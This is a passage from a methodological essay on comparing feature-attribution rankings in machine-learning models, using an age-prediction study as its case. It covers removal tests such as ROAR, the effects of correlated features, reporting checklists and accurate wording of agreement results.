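The second part of *AGOP-IxG* uses ROAR, a protocol that Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. ROAR replaces a method's highest-ranked features with their averages in the training data, retrains the model from scratch and measures the fall in accuracy. *AGOP-IxG* removes up to 50% of the features in steps, plots accuracy against the share removed and reports the area under the curve. A smaller area means the method found more useful features.

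The areas for five methods ranged from 0.3940 (integrated gradients) to 0.4005 (AGOP-IxG) on an income prediction dataset, and from 0.3743 (LIME) to 0.3834 (gradient times input) on a credit default dataset. *AGOP-IxG* concludes that all five methods identify comparably important features, because the areas differ by less than 3% within each dataset.

This area would be large even if removing features had no effect. On the income data, where the original accuracy was 81.5%, it would be half of that, or about 0.4075. Relative to that baseline, removing the features that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for AGOP-IxG. On the credit data, the losses were about 2.5 points for LIME and 0.7 for gradient times input. These figures are approximate, because a small error in the original accuracy would change them noticeably,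 but they suggest that the methods differed more than the areas imply. The results table also has no random ranking for comparison, so even the largest loss might be no more than chance would produce.

### A removal test for the age study

Biccari and colleagues acknowledge that ranking agreement alone is not enough to support a relationship between rollout and attribution. They ran no removal or retraining test, and ROAR could provide much of the missing evidence.

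The analyst would first average each method's ranks over several seeds, using only training records so that the test records don't influence which features are chosen. The analyst would then remove each of the following sets in turn, retrain the model and measure R² on the same test records.

| Features removed | Number | Compare with | A larger loss means that |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method's top six | 6 | Random sets of six | This head carries more predictive information than chance |
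| Features in both the rollout and gradient heads | s | Random sets of s | The methods agree on informative features |
| Features in only one of these two heads | 6 − s | The other head's unshared features | This method's separate choices are more informative |

The random sets are essential because removing any six variables could lower R² somewhat. If removing the shared features lowers R² more than removing any of 20 random sets, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If removing them lowered R² no more than removing random features, the overlap of 0.50 to 0.78 would be agreement on features that are not needed for the prediction.

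Comparing the unshared features is the most direct way to choose between the methods. When two top-six lists share four features, removing either list removes those four, so any difference in R² comes from the other two in each list.

Each set needs several retrainings because R² varies between seeds. In the 11-layer models, it averaged 0.692 with a standard deviation of 0.0056. With five retrainings per set, the difference between two sets would have a standard error of about 0.0035, so a difference below 0.007 would be hard to tell from seed noise. Three heads, one shared set and 20 random sets of each size make 44 sets, or 220 retrainings. This is demanding but feasible, since Biccari and colleagues trained 27 models on this cohort and ran their simulations on a laptop.

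The analyst can run a similar test on the tail, where the two methods disagree most. Single tail features may have too little effect to measure, so the analyst would remove larger blocks, such as the 20 tail features that gradient attribution ranks furthest above rollout, and then the 20 that rollout ranks furthest above gradient attribution. If removing the first block reduces performance more, the gradient order contains information about the tail that the rollout order lacks. Equal drops could mean that both orders are informative or that neither is. To tell which, the analyst can remove the upper and lower halves of each method's own tail. If a method's order is informative, removing the upper half should reduce performance more.

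### Correlated features and unrealistic inputs

Correlation between features complicates any removal test. Suppose age, in suitable units, equals A + B + C. All three features are standardised, A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and C is independent of both. The study's filter would have kept all three. The table shows how much R² falls when the analyst replaces features with their averages, first in the existing linear model and then after retraining.

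| Features removed | Loss in existing model | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A and B | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The existing model gives A and C equal weight, so removing either one reduces performance by the same amount. A model retrained without A can use B to make up most of the loss, so A appears much less important than C. Measuring how much information A and B carry requires removing both.

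Removal therefore favours a head that contains whole groups of correlated features. Removing a head with both A and B will reduce performance more than removing one with A alone, and a random set of six from the 72 features has only a 0.6% chance of containing any given pair. A fairer test removes whole groups and compares them with random groups of the same size.

Leaving the model unchanged avoids this substitution but creates unrealistic inputs. Among people whose value of B is two standard deviations above average, A averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Replacing A with its overall average of zero puts it 2.7 standard deviations below the average for this group. A linear model would still behave predictably, but a neural network was trained on few such combinations, so a large change in its output might reflect the unusual input more than the importance of A. Permutation importance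 has the same problem, because shuffling one feature breaks its correlation with the others.

Replacing A with a value drawn from people with similar values of B keeps the inputs realistic. But it mainly measures what A contributes beyond B, so it also gives correlated features less credit.

Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs because the new model learns from data in which A is always missing. But the new model is not the one that produced the rankings. If R² drops sharply after retraining, the other features cannot replace the information in A. A sharp drop in the existing model, on realistic inputs, shows instead that this model uses A. If removing rollout's top six features lowered R² in the existing model but not after retraining, the existing model would be relying on those features even though age can be predicted equally well without them.

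## Reporting the comparison

Readers cannot check a claim that two methods agree or disagree without the number of features, the cut-off and the formulas behind the rankings. A minimum report contains nine items, most of which take a line or two:

1. The number of features, n, and the rule for removing features before the analysis.
2. The exact formula for each score, including how it combines different people's scores and treats their signs.
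3. The cut-off k, the reason for it, and whether the analyst chose it before seeing the results.
4. The overlap as a count, such as "4 of 6", next to the count expected by chance, k²/n.
5. The overlap curve, which shows the chance-corrected overlap at every k.
6. Spearman's ρ over all n features, with its range over runs.
7. Each method's reliability, and what changed between runs.
8. One top-weighted measure, with its parameter if it has one.
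9. The treatment of tied scores and correlated features.

Without n, readers cannot tell whether an overlap exceeds chance. *MCIR* is a good example in other respects. It gives τ_b, Spearman's ρ and the Jaccard index of the top four side by side for each pair of methods, with a warning that these figures do not measure correctness. Over ten runs on a simulated dataset, the MCIR ranking and one based on Shapley effects had a mean ρ of −0.12 and a mean Jaccard index of 0.30, or roughly two shared features out of four. Chance alone would produce two shared features on average if the dataset had eight features, but only 0.4 if it had 40.

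The same applies to results at several cut-offs. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) usefully reports τ_b for the top k separately from τ_b for the complete list. On simulated vehicle data, repeated rankings had a Jaccard index of 1 at both k = 8 and k = 20. The index at k = 20 is always 1 if there are only 20 features, whereas a value of 1 with 200 features would be strong evidence of stability.

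*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a general reporting guide, recommends giving the range over runs as a 95% interval and stating the method and resampling unit. When the question is how much ρ varies with training, the unit is a complete run, not a feature. If ρ has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, the interval extends about 0.25 on either side of the mean with three runs and about 0.05 with 20. With only three runs, listing all three values is more informative.

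A reliability figure should also come with a statement of what changed between runs. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026) reran explanation methods with ten internal seeds and compared all 45 pairs of lists by rank-biased overlap. Only the explainer's seed changed between runs, so the result measures the explainer's own randomness, not how much the ranking would change after retraining. The 45 comparisons are not independent observations, because they come from only ten runs.

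Levi-Yosefi and colleagues state their tie-breaking rule in full, so readers can see that alphabetical order determines which tied features enter the top k, and that this could inflate the agreement.

Correlated features may need to be reported as tied even when their scores differ. Caraker and colleagues compared feature rankings from 50 models of a breast-cancer dataset that contains several measures of tumour geometry. One perimeter measure and one area measure, with a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48% of comparisons. Three other pairs changed order in 28% to 42% of comparisons, although published studies had presented the order of all four pairs as stable. The age study's filter would have removed one feature from each pair, since all four correlations are at least 0.96. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that changing the learning rate or tree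 depth can also swap correlated features with no meaningful change in accuracy, so the report should list the settings that were held fixed.

### The completed report for the age study

In this table, "supplied" means that Biccari and colleagues give the entry in their paper, and "arithmetic" means that it is calculated from numbers they give.

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Features | 72 of 75, after removing one from each pair with an absolute correlation of at least 0.85 | Supplied |
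| 2. PCA score | Sum of absolute loadings weighted by singular values, on standardised data | Supplied |
| 2. Rollout score | Column sums of the rollout matrix, averaged over people | Supplied |
| 2. Gradient score | Expected gradients, with 256 random test records as background | Supplied |
| 2. Remaining details | Which records the PCA used, and how the gradient scores combine across people | Missing |
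| 3. Cut-off | k = 6 | Supplied |
| 3. Choice of cut-off | Reason for choosing six, and whether the choice came before the results | Missing |
| 4. Overlap, rollout and gradient | 2 to 5 of 6 in individual runs | Supplied |
| 4. The same, averaged by depth | 3.0 to 4.7 of 6 | Arithmetic |
| 4. Overlap, gradient and PCA | About 2 of 6 on average | Supplied |
| 4. Overlap, rollout and PCA | "Few", with values only in a figure | Supplied |
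| 4. Chance level | 0.5 of 6 | Arithmetic |
| 4. Chance-corrected overlap, rollout and gradient | 0.45 to 0.76 across depths | Arithmetic |
| 5. Overlap curve | No cut-off other than six | Missing |
| 6. ρ over all 72 features | Close to zero for all pairs and depths, with values only in a figure | Supplied |
| 6. Spread of ρ | Range over the three runs at each depth | Missing |
| 6. ρ expected from the shared top features alone, rollout and gradient | 0.10 to 0.17 | Arithmetic |
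| 7. Reliability of rollout | About 0.65 to 0.80 between seeds | Supplied |
| 7. Reliability of gradient attribution | Higher than for rollout, with values only in a figure | Supplied |
| 7. Other reliability | PCA, and all three methods with a new sample of people | Missing |
| 8. Top-weighted measure | None | Missing |
| 9. Ties | No stated rule, though exact ties are unlikely | Missing |
| 9. Correlated features | Filter at 0.85 | Supplied |
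| 9. Group-level overlap | None | Missing |

The researchers could fill most of the gaps without training another model. They could calculate the overlap curve, the spread of ρ and a top-weighted measure using the rankings from their 27 models. For group-level overlap, they would also need the correlations between features. To measure the reliability of PCA, they would repeat it on bootstrap samples. They would need to retrain models only to measure how reliable rollout and gradient attribution are with a new sample of people.

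Biccari and colleagues rightly report both measures and acknowledge in the main text that the overlap depends on the choice of six features. They treat the partial agreement only as a source of hypotheses.

### Wording for the four outcomes

In the next table, a "high" overlap is well above chance, and a "high" ρ is well above the value that the shared top features would produce by themselves. The second condition matters most in short feature lists, where a shared top six can produce a large ρ even if the rankings don't otherwise agree. The example sentences use invented numbers for 72 features and k = 6.

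| Overlap | ρ | Accurate wording | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | "The methods share 5 of their top 6 features, and their complete rankings are similar (ρ = 0.80)." | Describing the two rankings as similar for this dataset | Claiming the same order within the top six, or the same explanation of individual predictions |
| High | Low | "The methods share 4 of their top 6 features, but their complete rankings are almost unrelated (ρ = 0.05)." | Drawing up a joint shortlist of the shared features | Claiming general agreement, or calling the lower ranks noise without reliability figures |
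| Low | High | "The methods order the features similarly overall (ρ = 0.90) but share only 1 of their top 6." | Saying that they broadly agree on which features rank high and low | Using one method's top six in place of the other's |
| Low | Low | "The methods share 1 of their top 6 features and ρ is 0.05, so neither measure shows clear agreement." | Saying that the choice of method changes the ranking, if both methods are reliable | Claiming that one method is wrong, or that they agree less than chance |

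None of the four outcomes shows whether the model relies on the top-ranked features. That requires a removal test or another intervention.

If the overlap is low and ρ is high, the analyst should check the overlap curve first. Features in only one method's top six may rank just below the other's cut-off, and then "the methods share 11 of their top 12 features" would describe the result better than the top-six overlap. If ρ is low, the wording depends on the methods' reliability. A ρ of 0.05 indicates that the methods order the features differently when both have a reliability of 0.8, but not when both have a reliability of 0.1.

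### Three misleading sentences and their corrections

For rollout and gradient attribution in the age study, an accurate summary would be: "On average, the two methods shared 3.0 to 4.7 of their six highest-ranked features, depending on model depth, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. No experiment has tested whether the models depend on these features." The sentence "The methods agree on the important features" omits the count, and "important" suggests that the model depends on these features.

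Two methods can produce uncorrelated rankings without either being wrong, so "The methods are uncorrelated, so one is wrong" is not a justified conclusion. An accurate version would be: "Over all 72 features, the rollout and gradient rankings had a correlation close to zero. Seed noise alone does not explain this, because each method's rankings correlated at about 0.65 or more between seeds. The two methods may measure different things."

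The study supports the statement "In an 11-layer model, albumin was among the six variables with the highest rollout scores." Writing "Rollout identifies albumin as a biomarker of ageing" would turn this result about one model into a claim about biology. Biccari and colleagues cite research that links albumin to health in older adults, but they call this a plausibility check, not a validation.

Cancer researchers face the same problem when they name genes or proteins that a model ranks highly. *Beyond XAI* (Modhukur, Patel and Lingasamy, 2026) proposes that the label should never be stronger than the evidence. A feature supported only by an attribution score is a "model-important feature", and it becomes a "candidate biomarker" only after researchers reproduce its association with the disease in independent biological material. Even "model-important" would be too strong for a feature with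 only a high rollout score.

### Errors to look for in review

Five errors can make agreement look stronger, weaker or more certain than it is:

- The paper reports only the favourable measure. Hwang and colleagues warn that two explanations can have nearly equal scores but different top features. If two features score 0.30 and 0.29 in one run and 0.29 and 0.30 in the next, the distance between the score lists is only 0.014, yet the top feature has changed.
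- The analyst chose k after seeing the results. Warning signs include an unusual cut-off with no explanation, or a different k for each pair of methods. The guide to performance metrics makes a similar demand of classification thresholds: the report should give the rule that set the threshold and the data used to set it.
- The paper compares raw overlaps across datasets with different n. Three shared features out of six give an overlap of 0.50 in any dataset. With 18 features, the chance-corrected overlap is 0.25, and two random rankings would share at least three 29% of the time. With 72 features, the figures are 0.45 and 0.6%.
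- An average hides the range over runs. Three runs that share 3, 3 and 3 features have the same mean as runs that share 1, 3 and 5. Similarly, a mean ρ of zero could come from values of −0.3, 0 and 0.3.
- A p-value treats correlated features as independent observations. With 72 features, a ρ of 0.25 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.035 if every order is equally likely. If the features form 24 groups of three that always stay together in both rankings, it is about 0.23.

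The last error is harder to correct than the others because the right p-value depends on how the features are related. Without a suitable null model, such as one that shuffles whole groups of related features, it is better to report ρ and its range across runs and omit the p-value.

### Published guidance from 2025 and 2026

There is no generally accepted standard for reporting explanations. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* contrasts this with predictive performance, which has well-established measures. Several groups have proposed checklists or frameworks, but these mostly cover how to describe and test a single explanation method, with less on how to compare two rankings.

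Sarpong and Commey provide the most detailed specification of the methods themselves. Their ten items cover:

- the model and the output it explains
- the definition of a feature
- the baseline
- the treatment of absent features
- the path or sampling scheme
- the mathematical properties of the method
- approximation error and random seeds
- sanity checks
- faithfulness and stability
- known failure modes

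This list expands the second item of the minimum report and adds faithfulness. The minimum report leaves faithfulness out because agreement between rankings cannot show that they are faithful. The list does not cover k, the chance level of overlap, or ties.

One of their worked examples shows why a test has to suit the score. In it, a credit-risk explanation passes a sanity check because its cosine similarity with scores from a model with random weights is below 0.1. The age study's rollout scores could not pass this check, because any two sets of positive, nearly uniform scores have a cosine similarity close to 1. The example's cut-off of 0.1 is not a general recommendation.

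Sarpong and Commey also describe four steps to take before reporting a disagreement between methods. The analyst checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same feature units, compares their baselines and treatment of absent features, and measures each method's approximation error against a more compute-intensive calculation. The analyst should call the disagreement substantive only if the methods match on all of these. Rollout and gradient attribution would fail at the first step, because rollout follows attention between features and does not explain a particular output. Their near-zero correlation would therefore count as a difference between the quantities they measure, not as a substantive disagreement.

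Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, come closest to addressing this comparison. They argue that established checklists for medical AI, such as TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM, do not fully cover explanations, and they propose 14 items for clinical decision support. For confidence, they recommend recomputing rankings on resampled data and retraining the model with different seeds. For consistency, they suggest top-k overlap and Spearman's correlation, the two measures in the age study, and mention Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, as an alternative. They do not ask researchers to report or justify k. They also note that methods may pick different features that reflect the same physiology, such as respiratory rate and oxygen flow, which is a clinical reason to count overlap by group.

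In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and two colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration present a reporting card for medical devices that explain their output. The card contains a description of the method and an assessment of its consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Consistency means that small changes to the input leave the explanation nearly unchanged. In their tests on synthetic mammograms, heatmaps changed noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. For rankings, the anaesthesiology review suggests repeatedly making small changes to the inputs and correlating the resulting ranks. The age study could do this by adding realistic laboratory error to the blood measurements, which would be a useful addition to item 7.

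Modhukur and colleagues grade the evidence for an explanation from E0 to E4. E1 requires a defined method and background, and E2 requires researchers to examine stability. E3 requires them to test faithfulness, examine correlated features and alternative methods, and report any disagreement. E4 requires the same attribution pattern in an independent dataset. By these criteria, rollout and gradient attribution in the age study would reach E2 because the researchers compared seeds, but not E3 because they did not test faithfulness. Both published cancer studies that Modhukur and colleagues grade reach only E1. Their framework also distinguishes evidence that nobody has looked for from a negative or inconclusive result, and the "missing" entries in a completed report should preserve that distinction.

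None of these four proposals explicitly includes reporting the overlap expected by chance. The closest general principle is the recommendation in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability researchers state their null hypotheses, uncertainty and scope. For top-k overlap, the simplest null hypothesis is that one ranking is random.

The proposals are also largely untested as reporting standards. Sarpong and Commey say the community has not ratified theirs, and Modhukur and colleagues say their criteria need empirical testing. Brankovic and colleagues call their checklist provisional and see it as a starting point for a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts works towards consensus over several rounds.
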